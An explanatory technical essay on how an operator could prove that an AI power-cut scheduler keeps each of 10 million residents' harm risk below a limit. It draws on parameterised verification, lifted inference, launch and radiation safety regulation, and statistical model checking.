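After tagging one resident of each known type, the operator still has an approximation and a list of types. A proof has to cover all 10 million residents, and no computer can go through every combination of states they could be in.

Suppose each of N residents is connected, cut off or harmed. Two residents have 3 × 3 = 9 joint states, and 10 million have 3^10,000,000, a number with almost 4.8 million digits. A model of counts records only how many residents are in each state. Each set of counts matches one way of placing two dividers in a row of N dots, where the dots before the first divider are connected residents, those between the dividers are cut off, and the rest are harmed. There are (N + 2)(N + 1)/2 ways to place the dividers, or about 5 × 10^13 for 10 million residents. Tagging one person, so that the model also records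 that person's state, triples this to about 1.5 × 10^14. Storing an eight-byte number for each of these states would take 1.2 million gigabytes.

*A Fast Model Counting Algorithm for Two-Variable Logic with Counting* (Sun, Klipfel and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for the number of possible counts. With p states per person, it is the binomial coefficient C(N + p − 1, p − 1), which grows roughly as N^(p−1). A fourth state, such as "running on a battery", would raise the total from 5 × 10^13 to 1.7 × 10^20.

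### One resident who could be anybody

The easiest way to prove the bound is to reason about an arbitrary resident i using only facts that are true of every resident, so that the conclusion holds for all of them. This works for the running-total rule. Resident i's total starts the year at zero, and the scheduler never lets a cut take it above ε, so p_i ≤ ε.

N does not appear in the proof, so the proof is the same length for ten residents as for ten billion. It also covers a baby born in June, because the baby's total starts at zero like everyone else's. The scheduler still has to store 10 million totals, but any ordinary database can do that.

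The proof assumes that the scheduler never underestimates the risk a cut poses to a resident. If one resident's battery has worn out without anyone noticing, the proof still holds for the other residents but not for that one.

Computer scientists call the search for such proofs *parameterised verification*, because the number of participants is a parameter left open. *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (2026) explains that the problem is difficult partly because there are infinitely many systems to analyse, one for each number of participants. No algorithm can settle every such problem, so researchers look for classes of systems they can handle. For example, *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) considers any number of agents built from a few fixed templates and checks statements such as "two agents are never in the restricted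 area at once".

### A short summary of everybody else

What happens to one resident often depends on the others, so the proof needs some information about them. In *Environment Abstraction for Parameterized Verification*, Clarke, Talupur and Veith (2006) keep one process (a running copy of a program), called the *reference process*, in full detail and replace all the others with a list of yes-or-no facts.

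In their small example, every process holds a numbered ticket and cycles through three steps. It can always move from step 1 to step 2, but it can move from step 2 to step 3 only if no other process has the same number. At step 3 it takes a new number and returns to step 1. Every other process, or neighbour, is at one of the three steps and has either the same number as the reference process or a different one, so there are six kinds of neighbour. The summary records whether at least one neighbour of each kind exists. These six yes-or-no entries and the reference process's own step give 3 × 2^6 = 192 abstract states, however many processes are running.

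Suppose the reference process is at step 2 with ticket 4. One other process is at step 1, also with ticket 4, and a thousand more are at step 3 with other tickets. The summary then has two yeses, "same ticket, step 1" and "different ticket, step 3", and the reference process has to wait because another process has the same ticket. Now the process at step 1 moves to step 2. The summary does not record whether it was the only one of its kind, so the abstract model allows two outcomes: "same ticket, step 1" may change to no or stay at yes. Only the first can happen here. The extra outcome may make a check fail unnecessarily, but it can't make one pass wrongly.

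Clarke and colleagues prove that if a suitable property holds in the abstract model, it holds for every number of processes. They used the method on two classic algorithms that let only one process at a time use a shared resource. Checking that no two processes ever use it at once took 0.1 seconds for one algorithm and 69 seconds for the other, on a computer with 512 megabytes of memory.

For the power cuts, the reference process could be resident i's home, and "same ticket" could become "same power line". This version of the method has no probabilities, so it can't establish p_i ≤ ε by itself. But it could establish the "never" statements that such a proof needs, such as that the scheduler never cuts off a home whose total has no room left. *Multi-Scale Verification of Distributed Synchronisation* (2018) does include probabilities, but its smaller model counts the participants, so it again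 doesn't represent each individual separately.

### Letting the others do their worst

Another approach is to prove a property of one part of a system, assuming the rest stays within stated limits, and then prove separately that the rest stays within them. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) applies this *assume-guarantee* reasoning to systems with random events.

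The six-hour shortage shows how it works. There, the scheduler cuts off each connected home at a rate of 0.375x per hour, where x is the fraction of homes still connected. Since x can't exceed 1, the rate for resident i can't exceed 0.375, whatever happens to the others. At that rate, with cuts that last two hours on average, i would spend 2.08 hours of each such evening without power. Five evenings would add at most 10.4 in a million to i's risk. This bound holds for any number of residents, but it is just above the limit of 10 in a million. (The mean-field approximation put the same risk at 8.4 in a million.)

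Suppose the operator can also guarantee that no more than 90% of homes are connected after the first hour. The rate is then at most 0.3375 from that point on, and the bound falls to 9.9 in a million, which passes. The guarantee is about a total, so a model of counts is enough to check it. If the guarantee could fail, the operator has to add the probability of that failure to i's risk.

A proof about one person may also have to combine several possible failures with a common cause. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, face this problem in estimating the risk that an AI agent leaks confidential data. Suppose one message has a 45% chance of being confidential and another a 25% chance. The chance that at least one is confidential would be 59% if the two were independent, but it could be as high as 70%. Finding the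 exact worst case for many such facts requires solving a problem whose size grows exponentially with the number of facts. Their relaxed version, which tracks only how pairs of facts are related, grows polynomially and never gives a figure that is too low.

### One proof for each type of person

If residents differ in ways that matter, the operator can sort them into T types and prove one bound per type. But T doubles with every yes-or-no fact the model records. The last column of the table is calculated assuming 0.2 seconds per type, about as long as the fast mean-field check took.

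| Yes-or-no facts | Types | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 3 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2.4 days |
| 24 | 16,777,216 | 39 days |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 6.8 years |

With 24 yes-or-no facts about each resident, there are more possible types than residents. A resident's district alone has 10,000 possible values, more than 13 yes-or-no facts can distinguish. The operator could check only the types that current residents belong to, which number at most 10 million, but a newcomer may belong to an unchecked type.

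It helps to group people by how they respond instead of by everything known about them. *Large Population Models* (Chopra, 2025) uses this idea in AgentTorch, a program for simulating whole populations. The simulated people differ in age, income, occupation and health, but many share a decision rule, so the program can work with a limited number of "archetypes". A harm bound would have to be checked for the most vulnerable member of each group, not just for the archetype, which is meant to be representative.

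### Checking only the extreme combinations

Sometimes the operator can show that risk never falls as a fact gets worse, for example as battery life gets shorter or help takes longer to arrive. Suppose five such facts have ten possible values each, which makes 100,000 types. The operator then only has to check the type with the worst value for all five. If risk moves in only one direction as each fact's value increases, but the operator doesn't know which direction, the highest risk is still at one of the 2^5 = 32 combinations of extreme values.

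One can prove that a shorter battery never helps by comparing two copies of the same year that have the same random inputs and differ only in i's battery. If i comes to harm with the longer battery, i must also come to harm with the shorter one.

Combining the worst value of each characteristic may describe a person who doesn't exist. Ada has a 90-minute battery and a neighbour who can bring a generator within 30 minutes. Ben has an eight-hour battery and would wait two hours for help. Both can get through a two-hour cut, but somebody with Ada's battery and Ben's wait would go half an hour without power. Planning for that imaginary person would be too cautious. The operator can avoid this by checking only the combinations that real residents have, skipping any that is at least as good in every respect as another resident's. Regulators of rocket launches and radiation also calculate the risk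 to a worst-placed person, who may be imaginary.

For some facts about a person, such as age, risk doesn't keep rising toward one end of the range. Babies and very old people may both be at greater risk than a 30-year-old, so the operator would have to split the age range and check each part.

The scheduler can also reverse how a fact about a resident affects their risk. Under any fixed schedule, a longer-lasting battery makes a resident safer, but a scheduler that uses battery records may give the longest power cuts to the people whose batteries last longest. A resident with a 90-minute battery might never have a long cut, while a resident whose battery is recorded as lasting 150 minutes gets 140-minute cuts and is in danger once the battery loses a tenth of its capacity. The proof therefore has to cover the scheduler and the residents together.

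### Lifted inference

*Lifted inference* uses types in models where people affect one another. Such a model consists of weighted logical statements, such as "if y cares for x and y's home has no power, x is at risk". Every possible world also has a weight, and the probability of an event is the total weight of the worlds in which it happens divided by the total weight of all worlds.

Sun, Klipfel and colleagues illustrate this with three coins for which heads has weight 2 and tails has weight 1. The weights of the eight worlds add up to (2 + 1)^3 = 27. Three worlds have exactly one head and weigh 2 each, and one has three heads and weighs 8. The probability of an odd number of heads is therefore (6 + 8)/27 = 14/27.

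With 10 million people, there are far too many worlds to list. The algorithm adds people one at a time and stores one total weight for each combination of type counts. This is enough because the possible ties between a new person and an existing one depend only on their types. The running time grows as N^p, where N is the number of people and p is the number of types.

| What the model contains | How the time grows with N |
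|---|---|
| Statements that involve at most two people | Polynomially |
| The same, plus counts such as "exactly two carers" | Polynomially |
| Two-person statements and one ranking of everybody, such as a waiting list | Polynomially |
| Two-person statements and two separate rankings | #P₁-hard in some cases |
| Statements that involve three people | #P₁-complete in some cases |
| Known facts about single people | Polynomially |
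| Known facts about pairs of people | In some cases not polynomially, unless P = NP |

#P₁ is a class of counting problems whose only input is a number, such as N. A fast algorithm for any of its hardest members would give fast algorithms for all of them, and nobody knows one. The result for three people comes from Beame, Gribkoff and colleagues (2014), in *Symmetric Weighted First-Order Model Counting*, and *Weighted First-Order Model Counting over Ordered Domains* (2026) proves the results for one and two rankings.

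A polynomial-time algorithm can still be far too slow. With three types, the bound is N^3 steps for N people, so 10 million people could require 10^21 steps, or about 30,000 years at a billion steps per second. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 types, and the upper bound on running time then grows as N^1,024. Beame and colleagues show that the problem is hard even for two-person statements when running time is also measured against the length of the model. Sun, Klipfel and colleagues tested their algorithm on networks in which every member has exactly five links. Two earlier methods could handle at most 35 and 44 members. The new one handled considerably larger networks, but the upper bound on its running time grows as the twelfth power of their size.

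The operator's data on who cares for whom cause another problem. Van den Broeck and Darwiche (2013) explain in *On the Complexity and Approximation of Binary Evidence in Lifted Inference* that known facts break the symmetries that lifted inference relies on. Facts about individuals cause limited difficulty. Facts about pairs are manageable if a few statements of the form "everybody in group A is tied to everybody in group B" can express them all. The smallest number of statements needed is the *Boolean rank*, and inference time may grow exponentially with it. If each resident relies on one of three clinics, the rank is 3, but if 50 ventilator users each have their own carer, it is 50.

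Van den Broeck and Darwiche suggest using fewer statements and accepting some errors. In their example with four objects, dropping one of three statements turns one true fact into a false one. In a harm model, that fact could identify a patient's only carer, so a sound verifier would also need a limit on the damage such errors can do.

### Why one proof is enough for differential privacy

In differential privacy, a bound proved for one arbitrary record holds for everyone. Suppose a health agency publishes the number of ventilator users in a region after adding random noise z, whose probability density is proportional to e^(−|z|/b). Let i be any resident. Adding or removing i's record changes the true number by at most 1, and shifting the noise by 1 changes its density at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/b). So i's record changes the likelihood of any published figure by at most that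 factor in either direction, which is about 1.1 when b = 10.

This short proof covers 10 million residents, whatever the other records contain. It works because the program treats all records alike and its designer controls how much each can contribute. Here, each record adds 0 or 1 to the total. If the agency were adding up medical bills instead, the program could cap each bill before adding it.

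People on a physical grid face different risks. Some live at the end of a weak line, some depend on machines, and one neighbour's heater may overload a transformer that serves the whole street. Nobody can cap how ill a person is, but the operator can create some of the missing symmetry. Limiting each cut to two hours caps everyone's exposure, and giving every ventilator user an eight-hour battery caps that group's vulnerability. If the batteries work and always recharge between cuts, a single proof shows that no ventilator in the region loses power because of a cut.

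### How hard it is to decide whether someone was harmed

Some definitions of harm are computationally hard to apply even to one person. Beckers and colleagues define harm through actual causation, and they prove in an appendix that deciding whether an action harms a given person is DP-complete, even in a model with no uncertainty. DP (unrelated to differential privacy) is the class of problems that combine a search for something that exists with a check that something else does not. To show harm under their definition, one must find a different action, and a set of variables to hold fixed, that would have left the person better off, and also check that no smaller part of the action already counts as the cause.

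Calculating the amount of harm is complete for a related class, FP^NP[log n]. One can list the possible amounts in order, check whether the harm is at least the middle one, and keep halving the list. Ten steps are enough for 1,000 possible amounts, but each step is a hard search.

Neither problem has a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, but Beckers and colleagues don't expect complexity to be a major obstacle in practice. They note that many models are small, and they suspect that symmetry will make the problem much easier than the worst case for large policy decisions. The results on lifted inference only partly support this suspicion, since symmetry helps with interchangeable residents but not with ties between particular people.

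The ordinary test of causation, whether the outcome would have been different without the action, also takes much less computation, and the amount grows polynomially with the number of alternative actions. If the rotation rule is the only alternative, there is one comparison to make. If every possible choice of which of the region's 10,000 districts to cut off counted as an alternative, there would be 2^10,000 alternatives.

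### Simulating all 10 million

An *agent-based simulation* represents every person separately but follows only one possible course of events at a time, so it stores 10 million current states and doesn't list the joint states that don't occur. The computation required usually grows in proportion to the number of people, as *DEpiABS* (2026) found for its epidemic simulator.

Simulations of this size are now routine. Chopra reports that AgentTorch simulates 8.4 million New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic in 5 minutes, compared with 50 hours for conventional software. *Design and Analysis of an Extreme-Scale, High-Performance, and Modular Agent-Based Simulation Platform* (2025) reports a measles model with 10.05 million people that ran 1,000 steps in 59 seconds on 72 processor cores, using less than 6 gigabytes of memory. At that speed, a year of hourly steps for the whole region would take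 about nine minutes. A version with a billion people took two hours.

The largest simulation, in *TeraAgent* (Breitwieser, Hesam and colleagues, 2025), has 501.51 billion agents on 84,096 cores. It reaches this size by dividing space among many computers, which works because its agents interact only with others nearby. This design suits a power grid less well, because the failure of one large power station affects everybody at once.

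Simulating richer behaviour takes more computation. Chopra notes that simulations in which a language model makes each person's decisions had been limited to between 25 and 1,000 people. *CitySim* (2025), which also uses language models, reports a performance test with up to a million simulated people. That test measured how fast the system stores and retrieves data during a simulated day, so it is little evidence of how realistic a million such residents would be.

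A simulation can show how somebody comes to harm, for example that a cut in one district stranded a carer who was needed in another. But each run covers only one possible year. A resident whose risk is 1 in 100,000 gets through almost every simulated year unharmed, so it takes a great many runs to tell them apart from a resident who is in no danger.

A proof covers every possible year in the model, including combinations of events that no run produced. If a proof attempt fails, though, it may be unclear whether the schedule is dangerous or the bound is just too loose.

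Simulations can also test the assumptions behind a proof, sometimes with only two runs. Suppose the proof assumes that longer battery life never puts a resident in more danger. The operator can simulate the same year twice, changing only one resident's recorded battery life. If that resident is safe with the shorter battery life but comes to harm with the longer one, the assumption is false.

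## Bounding the risk of the worst-placed person: rocket launches and radiation

Regulators of rocket launches and nuclear plants already limit the risk to individuals without naming anyone. They calculate the risk to a hypothetical person in a bad position and require that risk to be within the limit.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches under Part 450 of the federal regulations. eCFR's *Safety criteria* sets two main limits for each launch. The expected number of casualties among the public must not exceed 1 × 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000), and no member of the public may face a probability above 1 × 10⁻⁶ (1 in a million) of becoming a casualty. A casualty is someone who dies or needs hospital treatment for a serious injury. Both limits cover debris, toxic gases and blast waves. The limits are looser for staff at neighbouring sites, and aircraft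 have separate limits.

A launch can meet either limit and still exceed the other. If a lone angler has a risk of 1 in 10,000 and nobody else is in danger, the launch meets the collective limit, but the angler's risk is 100 times the individual limit. If 200 spectators each have a risk of 1 in a million, the launch meets the individual limit, but the expected number of casualties is twice the collective limit.

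As with the regional blackout, a rare disaster can meet both limits. A 1-in-10-million chance that the rocket hits a crowd and injures all 100 people in it would do so. Part 450 therefore has a further requirement, explained in FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024). The operator can calculate the expected number of casualties given that a particular failure happens, which is 100 in this example. If that number is above 0.001 for any reasonably foreseeable failure, the operator needs a way to abort the flight or evidence that the vehicle is reliable enough. A grid operator could adopt a similar rule for regional blackouts.

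Launch limits also have a simple baseline, because no debris falls if the rocket stays on the ground.

### How an operator shows compliance

Part 450 requires several linked analyses:

1. Estimate how likely the rocket is to fail, in what way and at what point in the flight. For a vehicle that has flown fewer than twice, the estimate draws on the record of similar newcomers.
2. Calculate where the debris from each failure would land, allowing for wind and for the speed at which the pieces fly apart.
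3. Map where people will be at the time of the launch, and whether they will be outdoors, in a building or in a vehicle. The map has to account for seasonal visitors and for spectators.
4. Calculate the chance that the debris injures a representative person in each place and type of shelter.
5. Find every area where the risk is too high, and clear it.

For a village, FAA's *High Fidelity Flight Safety Analysis* (2024) multiplies five numbers:

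expected casualties = P(failure) × (number of fragments) × P(a given fragment hits the village) × P(such a hit injures a given resident) × (number of residents).

Suppose the rocket has a 1% chance of failing in a way that sends 50 fragments towards a village. Each fragment has a 1-in-1,000 chance of hitting the village, and a hit has a 1-in-1,000 chance of injuring a given resident. Each resident's risk is then 5 in 10 million, half the individual limit. But if the village has 300 residents, the expected number of casualties is 1.5 in 10,000, which is above the collective limit.

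To get the individual risk, the FAA divides a group's expected casualties by the number of people in it. It does this for each population centre and type of shelter, then compares the largest result with the limit. The result is each person's risk only if everyone in the group faces the same risk. If the house nearest the flight path has a risk of 2 in a million, the village average can be lower.

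### Places instead of names

The map of hazard areas solves this problem for location. The operator lays a grid over the region and calculates the risk to a hypothetical person at each grid point. It then draws a contour around the points where the risk reaches 1 in a million, whether or not anybody lives there.

Let r(x, s) be the risk that the launch poses to someone at place x in shelter s. The operator checks that

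r(x, s) ≤ 1 in a million for every x outside the cleared area and every s in use there.

During a launch, person i is in some place x_i and some shelter s_i, so p_i = r(x_i, s_i), which is within the limit. The proof doesn't depend on who person i is, so it also covers a tourist who arrives an hour before the launch. A grid of 100 by 100 kilometres with a point every 100 metres has about a million points, whether 500 people live there or 5 million. The risk could be higher between grid points than at them, so the grid has to be fine enough, and operators commonly add a buffer zone around the contour.

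Clearing an area meets the remaining condition, that nobody is inside the contour, and Part 450 requires enough surveillance to verify this. If a ship strays into the hazard area during the countdown, the operator has to include the people on board in the risk calculation, using the ship's projected position. The limits apply at the moment of launch, so a low average risk over the launch window is not enough. The launch company XCOR Aerospace remarked that reducing the risk to a particular individual is easier than reducing the collective risk. This is because a single person, such as an angler, can move out of the way when a whole city can't.

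The map covers every location, but it doesn't account for differences in people's frailty. The injury curves in the FAA's guidance are for a typical member of the public, and a fragment that bruises a typical adult might seriously injure a frail one. Under a cautious alternative in the guidance, the operator counts every hit by hazardous debris as a casualty. If the launch still meets the limits, the operator doesn't need a model of injuries, and differences in frailty hardly matter.

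The safety record can't show whether these calculations are right. In *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016), the FAA kept the individual limit and noted that a record without casualties is to be expected after no more than a few thousand launches. Even 5,000 launches at today's collective limit would produce only 0.5 expected casualties, so there would probably be none on record even if every launch had carried the maximum allowed risk.

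### The representative person in radiation protection

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) publishes recommendations that many countries build into their regulations. Workers can wear dosemeters, but nobody can measure the dose that every member of the public receives from a nuclear plant, so the regulator calculates the dose to a *representative person*. ICRPaedia's *Representative person* (2019) defines this as someone whose dose is representative of the most highly exposed people, "excluding extreme habits".

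The method appears in ICRP's *Assessing Dose of the Representative Individual for the Purpose of Radiation Protection* (2005), a consultation draft written before "individual" was changed to "person". The assessor starts with what the plant releases and estimates the resulting concentrations in air, water and food in each place. The assessor then converts these concentrations into an intake using assumptions about habits, such as diet and time spent outdoors, and converts the intake into a dose using published coefficients for three age groups. The representative person is placed where the concentrations lead to the highest dose, provided that somebody could reasonably live there with the assumed habits.

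If local data on habits are unavailable, the assessor can use the 95th percentile of national or regional data. For many staple foods, this is about three times the average. But the ICRP advises against using the 95th percentile for every habit at once. Suppose a kilogram of local fish gives a dose of 0.004 millisieverts and a litre of local milk gives 0.0002. Suppose also that the average resident consumes 10 kilograms of fish and 100 litres of milk a year, and that the limit for the plant is 0.15 millisieverts.

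| Assumed habits | Dose from fish | Dose from milk | Total (millisieverts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for both | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 95th percentile for fish, average for milk | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 95th percentile for both | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

The plant passes on the second row and fails on the third. The ICRP would use something like the second row, because the main source of exposure gets the 95th percentile and the others get lower values. Somebody who ate three times the average amount of every food would eat an implausible number of calories. The habits must also be ones a person could keep up, generally for at least five years.

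An assessor can instead simulate the whole range of doses. The plant then complies if a person drawn at random has less than about a 5% chance of exceeding the limit. On its own, this rule could allow nearly 500,000 people in a population of 10 million to exceed the limit. The ICRP therefore adds that the representative person should stand for at most a few tens of people. If a similar group of that size exceeds the limit, the assessor has to redo the analysis, and compliance then depends on the group's average dose.

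The region's 50 ventilator users would be about the right size for such a group, but someone would first have to notice them. The ICRP warns that a small group can be hard to see in a large population's dose distribution, and advises assessors to follow up local people's reports of unusual exposures. A single person with extreme habits generally doesn't determine the result, unless those habits are likely to continue. The ICRP openly accepts a small probability that somebody exceeds the limit. Applying the limit to the representative person therefore protects nearly everyone, which falls short of the grid operator's promise to protect everyone.

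### When the method suits an AI system

An AI system that flies delivery drones over a city could use the launch method almost unchanged, because the danger from a falling drone depends on where people are and whether they are under a roof. For an AI system that controls a factory's emissions, the representative person would be a good starting point.

The method works less well when a system responds to individuals. A falling fragment follows the same path whoever is underneath, but a scheduler that reads account numbers can treat two neighbours differently, so their risk no longer depends only on where they are. The operator can fix this by including whatever the scheduler reads in the definition of a "place". That is manageable for a few facts, such as the power line and the type of medical device. For a chatbot that adapts to everything a user has written, each possible conversation would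 be a separate place, and there would be too many to map.

It also weakens when people's vulnerability varies more than their exposure. The ICRP can use only three age groups because, except for plutonium and similar elements, doses at different ages generally differ by less than a factor of three. In the power cuts, a resident on a slow line spends about 30% longer without power than an ordinary resident, but depending on a ventilator can multiply the risk by 1,000. A typical person in the worst place would be much safer than a ventilator user in an average place.

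A third difficulty is that Part 450 limits the risk per launch but sets no yearly total in its safety criteria. Someone who lives where every launch poses a risk of 1 in a million reaches a total risk of 1 in 100,000 after ten launches, which is the power-cut operator's allowance for a whole year. A mission that returns to Earth has a second allowance for the re-entry. Radiation protection handles repeated exposure better. The public dose limit is 1 millisievert a year, and regulators allow any one source only a fraction of it to leave room for others, according to the translator's preface to the Korean edition of ICRP's *Assessing dose of the representative person for the purpose of radiation protection*.

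For people who stay in one place, an operator can add up the year's risk maps. For people who move, the operator needs either a running total for each person, as in a dose register, or a more cautious sum of the highest risk on each map.

### The worst-placed resident

The operator can now define a worst-placed resident for the five evening shortages, starting with somebody who has no medical device. This resident lives on one of the slow lines and is at home for every cut. The ICRP would use the 95th percentile for time at home, but the operator can reasonably use the maximum here because many people are at home all evening. The mean-field approximation gave a risk for the year of 11.1 in a million for this resident, just above the limit of 10, and 8.4 in a million for a resident on an ordinary line.

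A launch operator would clear the area. The grid operator can't evacuate the people on the slow lines, but it can exempt those lines from some of the cuts. There are only a few such lines, so the exemptions hardly affect anyone else.

| Measure | Worst-placed resident | Risk per million |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays on a slow line | 11.1 |
| Each slow line is exempt for one evening | Stays on a slow line | 8.9 |
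| The same, but the lines are exempt on different evenings | Moves between two slow lines and misses both exemptions | 11.1 |
| All slow lines are exempt on the same evening | Spends that evening on an ordinary line | 10.6 |
| All slow lines are exempt on the same three evenings | Spends those evenings on ordinary lines | 9.5 |
| Crews reconnect the slow lines as fast as the others | Lives anywhere | 8.4 |

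The second row would satisfy a check of fixed addresses, but the next two rows show that it doesn't protect everyone who moves. Faster reconnection is the most robust measure because it removes the worst place, so it no longer matters who lives where or when they move.

The worst-placed resident could be someone on a ventilator with a 90-minute battery. If reconnection happens at a constant rate, 69% of cuts on a slow line and 47% of cuts on an ordinary line outlast the battery. No line is safe for this person, so the map has to show which lines serve ventilator users. The operator can then exempt those lines from cuts or supply larger batteries without knowing the patients' names.

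The operator does need to know when a ventilator moves. A patient who spends two weeks with relatives is like the ship that strays into the hazard area, except that nobody is watching for the patient. A ventilator that reports which power line supplies it would let the operator update the map before each power cut.

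## How many simulations it takes to certify millions of people

Each simulation follows one possible year, but a verifier can run the world model many times and infer a bound on each p_i from how often resident i is harmed. Computer scientists call this *statistical model checking*. Its certificates hold only with confidence 1 − δ, where δ is the permitted probability that a certificate is wrong, set here to 0.001.

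Each run draws its own weather and equipment faults and applies them to both copies of the world model, one with the AI scheduler and one with the rotation rule. H_i is counterfactual harm to resident i, so a limit on p_i also limits the increase in that resident's risk. If the operator instead measured each resident's total risk in separate runs, it would have to detect an increase of 1 in 100,000 on top of a background risk of 1%. Detecting that for all 10 million residents would take roughly 8 billion runs of each schedule.

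### The zero-failure rule

Suppose resident i comes to no harm in n runs. If p_i were above ε, the probability of such a clean record would be below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−nε). This is no more than δ if

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

When ε is 1 in 100,000, certifying one resident takes about 690,000 simulated years. *SMC-ES* (2026), a method for constructing controllers, relies on a theorem of the same form. Under that theorem, if a search finds no counterexample, the probability of failure is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ.

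With many residents, some who are above the limit could pass by luck. If 10,000 residents were just above it, about ten would have a clean record. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which ten independent tests, each with a 5% error rate, have a 40% chance of at least one error.

The remedy is to test each resident at an error probability of δ/N. By the union bound, the probability that anybody over the limit passes is then at most N × δ/N = δ. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction. It changes the rule to

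n ≥ ln(N/δ)/ε.

| People | Simulated years (millions) | Compared with one person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.38 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 1.84 | 2.7 |
| 1 million | 2.07 | 3.0 |
| 10 million | 2.30 | 3.3 |
| 8 billion | 2.97 | 4.3 |

Every tenfold increase in population adds only 230,000 runs. The runs must be independent of one another, but harms to different residents don't have to be, so a blackout may harm thousands of them in the same run.

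Although a δ of 0.001 is much larger than an ε of 0.00001, a certificate is very unlikely to be wrong by much. A resident with twice the permitted risk would have only about a 1 in 10^20 chance of getting through 2.3 million runs unharmed.

The computation is heavy but feasible. At the speed of the measles model, which simulates 10.05 million people, 2.3 million paired runs would take about 75 years on one 72-core machine, or four weeks on 1,000 such machines.

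### Safe residents who fail the test

Suppose everyone's true risk is 1 in a million, a tenth of the limit. In 2.3 million runs, each resident is harmed 2.3 times on average, and the chance of never being harmed is e^(−2.3), or about 10%. About nine million safe residents would therefore fail a test that allows no harm in any run. Adding runs makes this worse, because anyone with a risk above zero is eventually harmed.

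A better rule lets each resident pass with up to k harms. Someone just over the limit should have at most a δ/N = 10^−10 chance of passing. Someone at a tenth of the limit should have at most a 10^−10 chance of failing, so that all 10 million pass together with a probability of at least 99.9%.

Chernoff bounds show how many runs this takes. Let X be a resident's number of harms and μ its average. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality applied to e^(−sX) gives

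P(X ≤ k) ≤ e^(sk) × E[e^(−sX)] ≤ exp(sk + μ(e^(−s) − 1)).

For k below μ, the best choice is s = ln(μ/k), which gives

P(X ≤ k) ≤ e^(−D), where D = μ − k + k ln(k/μ).

The same expression bounds P(X ≥ k) when k is above μ. Either probability is at most 10^−10 if D is at least 23.03. With 9.5 million runs and k = 37:

- At the limit, μ is 95, so D = 95 − 37 + 37 ln(37/95) = 23.1.
- At a tenth of the limit, μ is 9.5 and a resident fails with 38 harms or more, so D = 9.5 − 38 + 38 ln(38/9.5) = 24.2.

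Both values are high enough. Chernoff bounds are slightly conservative, and an exact calculation reduces the requirement to about 8.4 million runs with up to 32 harms.

The closer people's true risk is to the limit, the more runs it takes to tell the two apart. These figures use Chernoff bounds:

| Everyone's true risk | Runs needed | Harms allowed per person |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.3 million | 0 |
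| 1 in a million | 9.5 million | 37 |
| 5 in a million | 54 million | 389 |
| 8.4 in a million | 665 million | About 6,100 |

The last row is the risk that the mean-field approximation gave for an ordinary resident during the evening shortages. Simulation is therefore much better suited to schedules with a wide safety margin.

The operator can save runs if it issues a single certificate for the whole schedule, and only when every resident passes. If Ines is over the limit, the schedule can pass only if she does, so testing her at δ keeps the chance of a false certificate at or below δ, however many other residents there are. An exact calculation then gives 4.1 million runs with up to 22 harms per person. But if anyone fails, the operator can't certify the others from these tests. To certify them and test those who failed with larger batteries, it needs the stricter δ/N.

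### Asking for too much accuracy

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), which checks a game-playing policy in a learned world model, takes its number of runs from Hoeffding's inequality:

n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2a²),

where a is the desired accuracy of the estimate. This works well for moderate probabilities. But for an accuracy of 1 in 100,000, with δ divided among 10 million residents, it requires about 1.2 × 10^11 runs, some 50,000 times as many as the zero-failure rule.

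Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible probability, including one half, where chance variation is greatest. *Confidence Intervals*, a documentation page for the model-checking tool UPPAAL, calls the formula overly conservative. At 95% confidence and an accuracy of 0.05, the formula requires 738 runs whatever the true probability is. Yet at the same confidence, 30 successes in a row put the probability of success above about 90%. This is the "rule of three", the zero-failure rule for one person with δ = 0.05, since ln(1/0.05) is about 3.

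The exact Clopper-Pearson method uses the binomial distribution to find which probabilities are compatible with the observed count. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) reports that this method needs at most 9,701 runs for an accuracy of 0.01 at 95% confidence, compared with 18,445 under Hoeffding's inequality. But an operator that fixes an accuracy of 1 in 100,000 in advance, without using the fact that the harms are rare, would need about 10^11 runs. The operator only needs to know whether p_i is below ε, which takes far fewer runs.

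### When each run covers one person

The number of runs grows with the logarithm of N only because each run shows what happens to everybody. Suppose a developer wants to certify a chatbot for 10 million users, and each simulation involves just one of them. Every user then needs 2.3 million separate simulations, and the total is

N × ln(N/δ)/ε = 2.3 × 10^13.

Even for the power cuts, only the number of runs grows logarithmically with population. Going from 10 million people to 8 billion takes 29% more runs, but each run simulates 800 times as many people, so the total computation grows about a thousandfold.

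When each person has separate data, stopping tests for people whose result is already clear also reduces the number of simulations. *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses* (2013) gives a procedure that limits both false rejections and false acceptances across all the tests. In one example with three data streams, it settles two hypotheses after seven observations and the third after ten. In the regional simulation, dropping one resident would save almost no computation, because that resident's demand still affects the neighbours.

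### Alternatives to dividing δ by N

Certifying a single person takes 0.69 million runs, so a better correction for multiple tests can reduce the 2.3 million by at most a factor of 3.3.

If the tests for different people were independent, each could have an error probability of 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N), which is slightly more than δ/N. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft point out in *What Are the Odds?* (2024) that the gain over δ/N disappears as the number of estimates grows. For 10 million residents, independence saves about 50 runs out of 2.3 million. Strong correlation can save more. If all the residents on a power line always came to harm in the same runs, one test per line would be enough.

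Residents who are exchangeable in the model form one type and have the same p_i, so each type needs only one test. With 10,000 types, the zero-failure rule requires 1.6 million runs. The operator can count 1,000 people of one type as 1,000 observations per run only if it can prove enough about how their harms are related. If a single storm harms all of them together, they provide no more information than one person.

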